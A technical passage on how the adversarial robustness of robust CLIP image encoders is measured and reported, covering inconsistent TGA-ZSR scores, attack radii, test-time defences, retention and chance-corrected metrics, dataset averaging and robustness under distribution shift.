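The idea came from pictures in which an attack moved the attention from an object to the background, but the average shift is slight. Yu and colleagues compared the original CLIP's attention maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 50 ImageNet classes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.310 for clean images and 0.303 for perturbed ones.

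#### The reported scores come from different encoders

In the 2024 paper's main result, TGA-ZSR reached 42.09% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at 1/255, almost ten points above PMG-AFT. Under AutoAttack, its lead shrank to 0.08 points, with 30.86% against PMG-AFT's 30.78%. The researchers acknowledged that the improvement against AutoAttack was limited.

But the two TGA-ZSR scores belong to different encoders. The main one used $\beta=0.05$, and the one for AutoAttack used $\beta=0.009$. The 2026 paper also uses a separate encoder for AutoAttack, with a score of 30.77%, and adds that this encoder's clean accuracy is 50.42%, against 56.44% for the main one. It says both sets of weights were chosen by validation under PGD at 1/255, which doesn't explain why the results differ. Neither paper gives an AutoAttack score for the main encoder.

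Xing and colleagues, who worked from the released code, tested a single encoder with every attack. The table also includes Zhang and colleagues' version.

| Version of TGA-ZSR | Source dataset | PGD at 1/255 | AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main encoder, β = 0.05 | TinyImageNet | 42.09% | Not reported |
| Encoder for AutoAttack, β = 0.009 | TinyImageNet | About 31% | 30.77% |
| Zhang and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 31.50% | 28.89% |
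| Xing and colleagues | ImageNet | 37.93% | 0.07% |

The "about 31%" is the score of an encoder with nearly the same weights, $\alpha=0.10$ and $\beta=0.01$. The two versions with PGD scores near 31% are almost as robust under AutoAttack. The version at 38% has practically no robustness, and its accuracy on STL-10 falls from 78.89% to 0.11%. Nobody has published the missing result for the version at 42%.

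#### Method, re-implementation or numerics

A general numerical fault in AutoAttack is unlikely, because TeCoA lost little in the same test. A fault specific to cross-entropy is also unlikely. Xing and colleagues ran a ten-step attack with the CW loss, which directly compares the score of the correct class with that of the highest-scoring wrong class. TGA-ZSR scored 38.24% under this attack, slightly higher than under PGD.

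The re-implementation may be part of the cause, since it used a different source dataset and the paper doesn't state the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. But the original experiments show the same warning signs, so the method itself, at certain weights, is the more likely cause.

The high PGD score appears only in a narrow range of the weight $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.08 to 0.09 cut the score from 42.09% to 32.31%, while clean accuracy fell by less than two points.

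Most of the gain also comes from the $\beta$ term, which uses only clean images. Adding it in the 2024 experiments raised robust accuracy by 10.25 points and clean accuracy by 6.52. Better clean accuracy can explain part of a gain like this, but hardly more points than clean accuracy itself rose. Comp-TGA, the 2026 extension, combines the attention map with a second one from the prompt "This is not a photo of a" plus the class name. With $\alpha$ at zero, its clean-image term alone raised the PGD score from 29.45% to 42.69%.

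TGA-ZSR's advantage disappears at a slightly larger attack radius. At 2/255, PGD reduced the main TGA-ZSR encoder's accuracy to 11.48%, below TeCoA at 14.20% and PMG-AFT at 19.64%. The re-implementation also scored below TeCoA, at 9.31% against 17.89%. Xing and colleagues suggest that TGA-ZSR overfits to the attack strength used in training.

A plausible explanation is that the encoder learns to resist the particular attack it trains on. The 2024 training attack took two steps of 1/255 within a radius of 1/255, and the 100-step test used the same step size. An encoder could do well on the few pixel levels that both attacks reach and badly on the levels in between, which APGD's smaller steps would reach. This remains a conjecture. Xing and colleagues report only AutoAttack's combined result, and separate results for each component would help test it. If only APGD broke the encoder, step size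 would be the likely cause, whereas if only Square Attack did, the gradients would be useless for attacking it.

Yu and colleagues did try an attack designed for each method. The attack on TGA-ZSR was also designed to distort the attention map, and it left 39.55% accuracy. This is some evidence in the method's favour, but the corresponding attack on TeCoA was just PGD and left 28.06%, more than AutoAttack's 26.55%. The researchers say these attacks may need refinement. Running AutoAttack on the main encoder would settle the question, and training one takes only three to four hours on a single RTX 3090 graphics card.

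Until then, the fair comparison with PMG-AFT uses the $\beta=0.009$ encoder, which is equally robust under AutoAttack and has 3.8 points more clean accuracy. This is a useful improvement, but much smaller than the headline result. Comp-TGA's corresponding encoder is slightly more robust under AutoAttack, at 31.41%, with 48.94% clean accuracy.

### Choosing the radius

Studies of CLIP mostly use perturbation limits of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, where 1/255 is the smallest possible change to a stored pixel value. RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, on the principle that the perturbation should never change the correct label.

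Robust accuracies measured at different radii are not directly comparable. In March 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier in RobustBench had 66.6% robust accuracy at 8/255. AdvFLYP with both regularisers, the most robust encoder at 1/255 in the experiments of Xing and colleagues, has 50.15% on CIFAR-10 at that radius and 0.65% at 4/255. Comparing only the 66.6% and 50.15% would badly underestimate the gap between the two models, though the RobustBench classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 and AdvFLYP was not.

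There is no conversion factor between radii either. These are AutoAttack averages over 14 datasets for encoders trained at 1/255:

| Encoder | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 20.97% | 3.42% | 0.14% |
| TeCoA | 32.17% | 16.57% | 2.49% |
| PMG-AFT | 33.89% | 17.00% | 2.26% |
| AdvFLYP | 34.94% | 19.01% | 4.15% |
| AdvFLYP with both regularisers | 37.74% | 20.35% | 3.98% |

When the attack radius doubles from 1/255 to 2/255, TeCoA loses about half its robust accuracy and FARE loses about five sixths. The ranking also changes at 4/255, where TeCoA scores higher than PMG-AFT and plain AdvFLYP scores higher than the regularised version, though by very little. The loss also depends on the dataset. At 2/255, TeCoA keeps 72% of its 1/255 score on Caltech101 but 23% on Stanford Cars.

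Averaging over radii hides these differences. The 2024 TGA-ZSR paper reports a mean of 20.45% for its own method and 19.27% for PMG-AFT over radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. TGA-ZSR is far behind at 2/255, so its small lead comes from the doubtful PGD score at 1/255 and a slight advantage at 4/255.

The training radius and twice that radius are a sensible minimum for testing. Testing at a very large radius is also an easy way to check the attack. Any perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a perfect attack would do at least as much damage at the larger radius. In tests by Yu and colleagues, 100-step PGD at 8/255 left the original CLIP with 14.03% accuracy on STL-10, while AutoAttack at 1/255 left it with 0.03%, so the PGD score was at least 14 points too high.

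### Defences applied at test time

Some defences leave CLIP's weights unchanged and do extra processing on each image at test time. Test-time counterattacks (TTC), from 2025, first add random noise to the image and measure how far its vector moves. If the vector moves unusually little, TTC treats the image as attacked and adds its own perturbation to push the vector away from where the attacker put it. Test-time adversarial prompt tuning (TAPT), also from 2025, adjusts learned prompts for each image before classifying it.

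These methods need no adversarial fine-tuning, but they make classification slower. TTC keeps clean accuracy high, at 62.73% on 16 datasets compared with 64.42% for the original CLIP.

These defences are also hard to test. If the attacker computes a perturbation for plain CLIP, the defence only has to undo one that wasn't designed to survive it, and the result applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. To test against an attacker who does know, the attack has to maximise the error of the final answer, after the noise, the counterattack or the prompt tuning has been applied.

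Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers and those that run an optimisation at test time from RobustBench because standard AutoAttack is not reliable against them. Randomness makes the gradients noisy, and calculating gradients through an optimisation is difficult or takes a lot of computation. An attacker can average gradients over many random runs, and can either calculate them through every step of the defence or replace the difficult steps with an approximation.

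TTC does badly even without such a tailored attack. Yu and colleagues measured 41.14% accuracy under PGD at 1/255, close to TGA-ZSR's headline score, but 6.97% under AutoAttack. On EuroSAT, TTC scored higher under AutoAttack (15.89%) than under PGD (10.58%), so the 6.97% may overstate its robustness.

*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) tested TTC on ten fine-grained datasets with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. On ViT-B/32, robust accuracy was 6.8%, 3.9% or 1.3%, depending on the size limit for TTC's counterattack. TTC's developers had reported an average of 23.93% on five other datasets, at the same radius but with only ten steps.

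The same work proposes a stronger defence, MAC, which makes several randomly altered copies of the image, counterattacks each one and averages the results. MAC scored 45.2% in the ten-dataset test, but two details suggest that standard PGD was not attacking the whole defence. Without the small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale, MAC's score fell to 6.0%, so nearly all its apparent robustness came from image changes that the attack did not account for. On FGVC Aircraft, with ViT-L/14, MAC scored higher on attacked images (31.3%) than on clean ones (28.0%), which would be impossible under a perfect attack.

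The supplement to *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* also describes an attack that runs the complete defence at every step but calculates gradients as if the defence did nothing. This common approximation can push the attack in a poor direction, so surviving it is weaker evidence of robustness than surviving an attack with exact gradients. Each MAC counterattack has only four steps, which may be few enough to calculate gradients through them directly.

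### What to report with a robust accuracy

- **The attack and its losses.** "AutoAttack" should mean the standard four attacks, and a study that used only some of them should name those.
- **The number of steps, the step size and the starting point.** For PGD, "100 steps" alone says little about the attack's strength.
- **The radius, in training and in testing.** Each test radius needs its own score.
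- **The number of images per dataset and how the researchers chose them.**
- **The encoder behind each score.** Clean accuracy and the results of all attacks should come from the same weights.
- **The path of the gradients.** The report should state whether they pass through the whole defence, including any random or test-time steps, and name any approximation.
- **The original CLIP's score under the same attack.**

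## Calculating how much robustness carries over

A robust accuracy on its own doesn't show what the robust training cost, or how many correct answers the attack took away. On Flowers102, the original ViT-L/14 version of CLIP classifies 79.2% of unaltered photographs correctly. After FARE training on ImageNet at 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues measured 58.1% on unaltered photographs and 31.3% under attack at 2/255. The original 79.2 points therefore split into three parts:

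$$79.2=\underbrace{21.1}_{\text{clean cost}}+\underbrace{26.8}_{\text{attack loss}}+\underbrace{31.3}_{\text{robust accuracy}}$$

The clean accuracy drop is the original CLIP's clean accuracy minus the robust encoder's. Attack loss is the robust encoder's clean accuracy minus its robust accuracy. A fourth measure, retention, is the robust encoder's robust accuracy divided by its clean accuracy, here 31.3/58.1 = 0.54. The next table adds the TeCoA encoder with the same training radius.

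| Flowers102, attack at 2/255 | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 58.1% | 38.4% |
| Robust accuracy | 31.3% | 24.1% |
| Clean cost | 21.1 | 40.8 |
| Attack loss | 26.8 | 14.3 |
| Retention | 0.54 | 0.63 |

FARE's encoder is the better choice for flowers because it gets more images right than TeCoA's, both with and without an attack. But TeCoA's encoder has the smaller attack loss and the higher retention because it had fewer correct answers to lose. Neither measure is suitable for ranking encoders unless their clean accuracies are similar.

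### Clean cost

Papers on robust classifiers usually report a robust model's clean accuracy, but not what the same network achieves after normal training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) therefore compares all 186 robust models in RobustBench with ordinary models. The gap in clean accuracy depends heavily on the choice of ordinary model. On ImageNet, the robust models trail ordinary models of the same architecture by 8.5 points on average, but they trail the best ordinary model by 17.9.

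Robust CLIP encoders don't have this problem, since the original CLIP is the exact reference for each one.

The dataset matters more. TeCoA training at 4/255 raises clean accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet but lowers it by an average of 18.9 points on the 13 unseen datasets.

The drop in clean accuracy is also a net figure. A drop of 21.1 points could mean that 21.1% of the images went from correctly to incorrectly classified and none went the other way, or that 25% became incorrect and about 4% became correct. Telling these cases apart requires results for individual images.

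Whether a given cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out. The Flowers102 numbers allow a rough calculation. Suppose attackers perturb a share $q$ of the images, and the original CLIP gets all of those wrong. The two encoders then give equally many correct answers when

$$q=\frac{\text{clean cost}}{\text{clean cost}+\text{robust accuracy}}=\frac{21.1}{21.1+31.3}\approx 0.40.$$

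If attackers perturb fewer than 40% of the images, the original CLIP classifies more images correctly overall. But if an error on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the original CLIP does less harm overall only when attackers perturb fewer than about 6% of the images.

### Attack loss and retention

Many studies report the attack success rate, which is one minus retention. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines it as the share of correctly classified images that become misclassified under attack. For FARE on Flowers102, the rate is 46%. *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers this rate to robust accuracy because robust accuracy also depends on each model's accuracy before the attack.

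That reason is fair for comparing attacks on one encoder, because the clean accuracy is then fixed, but it is weaker for comparing datasets. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors under image noise, uses the same ratio to measure retention and calls it independent of absolute performance, so that it can compare models and datasets. It also reports a linear relationship between accuracy and this ratio. FARE's encoder shows a similar pattern. At 2/255, its retention is 0.93 on STL-10 (96.0% clean accuracy), 0.54 on Flowers102, and 0.37 on FGVC Aircraft (22.0% clean accuracy). Low retention on aircraft could mean that robustness transferred badly, or just that CLIP's correct answers there had small margins to begin with.

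*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) counts an image towards robust accuracy only if the classifier also gets the unaltered image right. Retention above 1 therefore usually means that the clean and robust scores come from different images. Even plausible values are imprecise, because with 1,000 attacked images, sampling error alone puts FARE's retention of 0.54 on Flowers102 anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.59.

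### When clean accuracy is close to chance

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020) also used retention in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, and warned that a model guessing at random would get a perfect score of 1. Robust encoders come close to this on PCAM, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. FARE's encoder has a retention of 1.00 on PCAM at 2/255, its highest on any of the 13 datasets, although its clean accuracy there is 50.0%.

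Retention near chance can just as easily be low. *Robustness in Both Domains* reports these PCAM scores for three sizes of robust encoder at 2/255:

| Encoder | Clean | Robust | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.9% | 22.1% | 0.37 |
| ViT-H/14 | 50.4% | 37.9% | 0.75 |
| ViT-g/14 | 52.5% | 26.5% | 0.50 |

The encoder with the highest retention is the one whose clean accuracy is closest to guessing.

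EuroSAT has the same problem, since it has ten classes and guessing gives about 10% accuracy. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on MS-COCO instead of ImageNet. Their FARE encoder's accuracy on EuroSAT was 10.1% on clean images, 3.7% under attack at 2/255 and 6.8% at 4/255. Its retention rose from 0.37 to 0.67 when the attack radius doubled, which can't reflect real robustness. Their TeCoA encoder's retention at 2/255 was 0.63 on both CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, but its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 38.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.5% to 11.1% on EuroSAT, where the result is hardly better than guessing.

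Researchers have little guidance for cases where clean accuracy is low. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) studies how attacks progress step by step, but only on models with clean accuracies between 84% and 92%, and only on images that a model classifies correctly when clean. It describes severely degraded clean accuracy as an open question. Robust CLIP encoders often have clean accuracies far below 84% on unseen datasets.

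### Correcting for chance

A simple correction puts guessing at zero. For an accuracy $a$ and a chance level $c$, both written as fractions,

$$a_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

A perfect classifier still scores 1, and one that does worse than guessing scores below 0. *MuseBench* (2026) uses the formula for multiple-choice questions with different numbers of options, because a raw score of 50% can be good on some questions and poor on others.

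Flowers102 has 102 classes, so the correction barely matters there. FARE's clean accuracy goes from 58.1% to 57.7% and its robust accuracy from 31.3% to 30.6%. For the TeCoA encoder trained on MS-COCO, it separates the two datasets that retention made look alike:

| | Clean, corrected | Robust, corrected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55.6% | 31.1% | 0.56 |
| EuroSAT | 8.3% | 1.2% | 0.15 |

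The ratio is retention calculated from corrected scores. On EuroSAT, it gives a much more sensible result than plain retention, but it is unreliable when the corrected clean accuracy is near zero. For FARE on PCAM, it would require dividing by zero.

Corrected robust accuracy can be negative because an attacker can push a classifier far below chance. The original CLIP's robust accuracy of 0% becomes −1% on Flowers102 and −100% on PCAM. If the classes are equally large, a program that always gives the same answer has a corrected score of zero, even under attack. Otherwise, the share of the most common class is a better value for $c$.

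None of these measures compares the result with accuracy on the source dataset. At 2/255, FARE's average robust accuracy is 6.5 points lower on the unseen datasets than on ImageNet, and TeCoA's is 18.3 points lower. TeCoA loses more of its robustness, though part of each drop may reflect the datasets themselves, since some are harder than others even without an attack. Effective robustness is the difference between a score and the score that accuracy on the source dataset would predict.

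### Two datasets can decide an average

The averages for Schlarmann and colleagues' encoders trained at 4/255 are also fragile. Under attacks at 4/255, the published means over 13 unseen datasets are 32.4% for FARE and 31.9% for TeCoA, so FARE appears slightly more robust. The sums below are new calculations from the published score for each dataset.

| Datasets in the mean | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|
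| All 13 | 421.9 / 13 = 32.45% | 415.0 / 13 = 31.92% |
| Without PCAM | 371.7 / 12 = 30.98% | 371.0 / 12 = 30.92% |
| Without PCAM and EuroSAT | 360.6 / 11 = 32.78% | 364.4 / 11 = 33.13% |

FARE's total across the thirteen datasets is 6.9 points higher than TeCoA's. FARE leads by 6.2 points on PCAM (50.2% to 44.0%) and 4.5 points on EuroSAT (11.1% to 6.6%), but trails by 3.8 points on the other eleven datasets combined. Its scores on PCAM and EuroSAT are about what an encoder would get by giving every image the same answer.

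The two encoders are level at 4/255. With both datasets removed, TeCoA leads by only 0.35 points, and the sampling error of each 13-dataset average is about ±0.7 points with 1,000 images per dataset. Results also vary between training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained the same version of SAFT three times, and its average robust accuracy over 15 datasets had a standard deviation of about one point.

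At 2/255, removing PCAM and EuroSAT affects the published result much less. FARE's lead of 3.6 points over TeCoA barely changes, at 48.5% to 44.9%. The lead is larger in the MS-COCO experiment, where FARE averaged 37.7% at 2/255 against TeCoA's 26.9% on 11 datasets that don't include PCAM. Removing EuroSAT widens that gap from about 11 points to almost 13.

One or two datasets can determine which method has the higher average, even when accuracy on them isn't near chance. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison at 1/255, PMG-AFT averages 27.5% over 15 unseen datasets and TeCoA averages 26.0%. Without CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, TeCoA is ahead, with 26.3% to PMG-AFT's 25.9%. The CIFAR scores are sound, but the two datasets are closely related, and PMG-AFT does unusually well on both.

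### Alternatives to the plain mean

The plain mean is easy to check and to compare with results from other papers that use the same datasets, but its weighting depends on which datasets happened to be available. The next table applies several other summaries to the same two encoders, also newly calculated from the published scores.

| Summary | FARE at 2/255 | TeCoA at 2/255 | FARE at 4/255 | TeCoA at 4/255 |
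|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 45.9% | 42.3% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
| Mean of chance-corrected scores | 40.4% | 36.7% | 26.5% | 25.5% |
| Mean by dataset type | 40.6% | 37.6% | 30.4% | 28.8% |
| Median | 41.6% | 43.0% | 30.9% | 34.2% |
| Worst dataset | 8.2% | 5.0% | 2.6% | 2.1% |

Chance correction increases PCAM's influence, because the formula divides by 0.5 on a two-class dataset, which doubles every difference. FARE's 6.2-point lead on PCAM becomes 12.4 points, almost its entire lead in the corrected total at 4/255. Setting negative corrected scores to zero would put TeCoA slightly ahead. Corrected scores are useful for interpreting results on one dataset at a time, but they don't fix an average that includes datasets the encoder can't classify.

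**A mean by dataset type** first averages the datasets within each type, then averages the types. *AGFT* (2026) sorts its 14 unseen datasets into five families, so its results could be averaged this way. The calculation here uses six types: general objects, fine-grained categories, variants of ImageNet, textures, satellite images and tissue. This keeps four datasets of everyday objects from counting four times as much as one of satellite images, so it suits a user who expects many kinds of images. But EuroSAT and PCAM, the only datasets of their types, now count for a sixth each instead of a thirteenth, which misleadingly triples FARE's lead at 4/255 to 1.5 points. A type should have at least two usable datasets before its average is given this much weight.

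**The median** is meant to limit the effect of unusual datasets, but with 13 datasets it is the score on whichever one ranks in the middle. For both encoders and both radii, that dataset is ImageNet-S, a collection of sketches on which TeCoA does better than FARE. At 2/255, FARE therefore has the lower median even though it scores higher on 11 of the 13 datasets. It is better to subtract TeCoA's score from FARE's on each dataset and take the median of the differences. This puts FARE ahead by 2.9 points at 2/255 and 0.1 at 4/255, which matches the rest of the evidence.

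**The worst dataset** matters when a system must work on every kind of image it receives. FGVC Aircraft always has the lowest raw accuracy here, and even the original CLIP gets only 31.8% on it. The minimum therefore reflects the difficulty of naming aircraft more than the effect of robust training. The half-point difference at 4/255 is also well within sampling error.

A mean over only the datasets where the encoder beats chance measures how robust the encoder is where it still works. The filter has to use clean accuracy and keep the same datasets for every encoder compared.

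*Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) shows how to test whether a score beats guessing. A random guesser's number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, which gives the probability $P$ that a guesser does at least as well as the encoder. If the researcher tried $t$ prompts and kept the best, that score should be compared with the best of $t$ guessers, and the probability becomes $1-(1-P)^t$. On 1,000 PCAM images, a single prompt needs about 53% accuracy to beat guessing at the usual 5% level, and the best of ten prompts needs about 54%.

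FARE's clean accuracy of 18.3% on EuroSAT easily beats chance in this sense, so the test would drop only PCAM and leave the two encoders tied at 4/255. A stricter filter that requires a corrected clean accuracy of at least 20% from both encoders would also drop EuroSAT and FGVC Aircraft, and TeCoA would lead by 36.2% to 35.8%. Any such cut-off is a matter of judgement, so researchers should choose it before they see the robust scores.

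The filter can also hide accuracy lost in training. Excluding PCAM is easy to justify because the original CLIP couldn't do the task either. On EuroSAT, however, the original CLIP scored 62.6%, and FARE training lowered that by 44.3 points. An average without EuroSAT fairly describes robustness on the other datasets, but it makes the encoder look better for having lost most of its accuracy on EuroSAT. The average should therefore be reported with the drop in clean accuracy on each excluded dataset.

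### A reporting template

A table with one row per dataset lets readers calculate any of these averages for themselves. These rows are for FARE trained and attacked at 4/255 and 2/255 respectively:

| Dataset | Chance | Original CLIP, clean | Robust encoder, clean | Robust accuracy | Clean cost | Attack loss | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 1% | 83.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% | −1.4 | 8.0 | 0.91 |
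| Flowers102 | 1% | 79.2% | 58.1% | 31.3% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 0.54 |
| EuroSAT | 10% | 62.6% | 18.3% | 12.8% | 44.3 | 5.5 | Near chance |
| PCAM | 50% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 2.0 | −0.2 | Near chance |

Below the table, a study should give:

- the plain mean over all unseen datasets, and the mean without those on which the original CLIP is near chance;
- the names and clean costs of any other datasets left out of an average;
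- for each pair of encoders, the median difference and the number of datasets on which each one leads;
- the spread over repeated training runs, or a statement that there was only one run;
- the method for averaging retention, if the study does so. For FARE at 2/255, dividing the mean robust accuracy by the mean clean accuracy gives 0.75, while averaging the 13 separate ratios gives 0.71.

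## Predicting robustness on new images of the same classes

Attacking an encoder on a dozen datasets takes a lot of computing time, and its developers have usually attacked it on the source dataset already. If its robustness there predicted its robustness on the other datasets, they could skip most of the remaining attacks. Prediction should be easiest when the new images show the same classes as the source dataset, because the prompts stay the same and only the images change.

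### Source and shifted scores for 706 models

Li and colleagues tested robustness on new images of the same classes for 706 models in OODRobustBench. The models are mostly classifiers with a fixed list of classes, adversarially trained on a single dataset. They are not CLIP encoders, so the results only suggest how CLIP might behave.

The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts, which change the images but not the classes. Eight of these are new collections of images, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The ImageNet ones are ImageNet-V2 (new photographs, collected like the originals), ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions), ImageNet-A (photographs that ordinary networks get wrong) and ObjectNet. The other 15 shifts are corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. The new collections and the corruptions each count for half of a model's overall score.

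Each model needs 80 rounds of attack, which is too many to run with AutoAttack, so Li and colleagues used MM5, which is about 32 times faster. They checked MM5 against AutoAttack on the public RobustBench models, and the results differed by 0.16 points on average.

| Training and attack | Models | Average drop in robust accuracy | Extrapolated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | 396 | 18 points | 66% |
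| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 239 | 20 points | 71% |
| ImageNet, radius 4/255 | 56 | 27 points | 43% |

The second setting limits the length of the whole perturbation, treated as a vector, rather than the largest change to any pixel value. The paper's introduction gives average drops of 18, 31 and 24 points, but these figures apparently also include tests with new kinds of attack.

More robust models lose more percentage points of robust accuracy, which Li and colleagues describe as diminishing returns. The best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 falls from 70.7% to 44.4%, and a much weaker one falls from 43.3% to 25.3%. But the better model keeps a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy, 63% compared with 58%.

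For each shift, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a model's robust accuracy on the shifted images from its robust accuracy on the source dataset. For most shifts, the line accounts for more than 90% of the variation between models (R² > 0.9). Clean accuracy on the source dataset hardly predicts robust accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images, and predicts it only weakly for ImageNet.

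The straight-line fit is worse for ImageNet-A, for renditions of the CIFAR-10 classes, and for noise, fog and reduced contrast. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the weakest models worsens the fit for several of these shifts, which makes it less useful for choosing between good models. One model lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, although three other versions of the same method had no such drop. Straight-line fits can also fail for clean accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) finds that wrong labels combined with irrelevant image features can reverse the relationship, so that models with better source accuracy do worse on shifted data.

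Fitting a line like this normally requires labelled images from the new dataset, but Li and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels. It measures how often two robust models predict the same class on attacked images. Agreement on the source images predicted agreement on the shifted ones with an R² of 0.99 for a re-collected version of CIFAR-10 and 0.95 for impulse noise.

### The 43% ceiling

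The slope of a line gives the gain in robust accuracy on shifted images for each point gained on the source dataset. For ImageNet photographs with artificial fog, the slope is roughly 0.1, so a gain of 10 points on ImageNet comes with a gain of about one point on the foggy photographs.

The line for the overall ImageNet score is steeper. Working backwards from the published results for individual models gives approximately

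$$\text{predicted robust accuracy on shifted images}=0.485\,x-5.8,$$

where $x$ is the robust accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. Ten points on ImageNet are therefore worth about five on the shifted images. At $x=100$ the formula gives 42.7%, which matches the published ceiling of 43%. If the trend continued, even a model that no attack could fool on ImageNet would fail on more than half of the shifted images under attack.

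The ceiling is a long extrapolation from a line based on 56 models, the best of which had a robust accuracy of 59.8% on ImageNet. It reflects the trend among the training methods of 2023, and a new method could follow a different line.

Some of the drop may also come from the images themselves. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered the pixel values of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, while keeping the pictures recognisable. They then trained new networks on each version and tested them on that same version, so robustness did not have to carry over from one version to another. Ordinary networks had similar clean accuracy on all versions, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks differed widely.

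Fog could make images harder to defend in this way, because it reduces contrast. Suppose two neighbouring areas differ by 40 steps of pixel value in clear air and by 10 in fog. An attacker with a radius of 4/255 can lower the brighter area by four steps and raise the darker one by four, which removes a fifth of the difference in clear air but four fifths in fog. This would help explain why fog and reduced contrast cause two of the largest drops on CIFAR-10, at 30 and 32 points. Adversarially training a network on foggy images would show how much of the drop remains once the training data includes fog.

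### Adversarial effective robustness

The line also makes it possible to compare models with different robust accuracy on the source dataset. Adversarial effective robustness (AER) is the distance of a model above or below the line:

$$\text{AER}(f)=R_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\big(a\,R_{\text{source}}(f)+b\big).$$

Here $R$ is the robust accuracy of model $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of a line fitted to a group of models. A positive value means more robustness carried over than is usual for a model with that source score.

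Li and colleagues tested ViT-B and the two other image networks below. ViT-B has a robust accuracy of 45.9% on ImageNet, so the line predicts $0.485\times45.9-5.8\approx16.5\%$ on the shifted images. The measured value is 18.0%, which gives an AER of +1.5 points.

| Model | Robust accuracy on ImageNet | Predicted on shifted images | Measured on shifted images | AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 43.6% | 15.4% | 14.1% | −1.3 |
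| ViT-B | 45.9% | 16.5% | 18.0% | +1.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.0% | 21.4% | 21.7% | +0.3 |

ViT-B has the highest AER, but ConvNeXt-B is the better choice for a user because it classifies more attacked images correctly. AER is more useful for finding methods that might change the trend.

Few of the methods did so. Li and colleagues tested extra training data, altered training images, larger models, other architectures and many forms of adversarial training. Under dataset shift, the AER values they list for individual models range from −1.9 to +2.6 points, and the model at +2.6 has a robust accuracy of only 3.4% on the shifted images.

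### Training on several domains

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They found that robustness does generalise to unseen domains, where a domain is a set of images with a common style or origin. They trained a network on several domains and tested it on one they had left out. The classes were the same in every domain.

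The network was a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. Half of the training loss came from clean images and half from images perturbed at a radius of 2/255. The robust accuracies below are for AutoAttack at the same radius.

| Dataset | Domains | Source, clean | Source, robust | Unseen, clean | Unseen, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 92.8% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
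| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 72.0% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 34.0% |
| VLCS | Photographs from four older datasets | 79.7% | 58.8% | 69.2% | 47.1% |
| TerraIncognita | Wildlife cameras in different places | 71.6% | 52.9% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from different hospitals | 95.3% | 83.3% | 91.4% | 61.0% |

With ordinary training, robust accuracy on the unseen domain was below 0.4% on every dataset. So the robustness in the last column comes from adversarial training on other domains, and it is substantial on four of the five datasets.

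TerraIncognita is the exception. The network recognised few of the animals in a new place even without an attack, so it couldn't be robust on the rest. Ordinary training had the same problem, and its clean accuracy fell from 86.7% to 44.1%.

#### The medical experiment

In Camelyon17, the network has to tell whether a tissue image contains a tumour. This is closer to a real use, because a hospital might well use a network trained on other hospitals' slides. Alhamoud and colleagues trained on images from four hospitals and tested on a fifth.

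Clean accuracy fell by only 4 points in the new hospital, but robust accuracy fell by 22, so a hospital that checked only clean accuracy would miss most of the problem. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images, did better, with 67.6% robust accuracy in the new hospital. With two classes, chance is about 50%, so 61% is only about 11 points better than guessing.

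As in the chest X-ray tests, the adversarial training used images of the same kind as the test, not everyday photographs.

#### Visual similarity as a predictor

Alhamoud and colleagues tried using the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to predict which domains robustness would be low on. FID compares the statistics of the features that a standard network computes for two sets of images, and it is low when those statistics are similar.

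They trained on three of the four PACS domains at a time and measured certified robustness on the fourth. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a certain size alters the prediction. It carried over best to photographs, even though photographs had the highest FID from the other three domains, 34.3, and so should have been the hardest case. For shifts in the image's position, the average size covered by the guarantee was even slightly larger on photographs than on the training domains.

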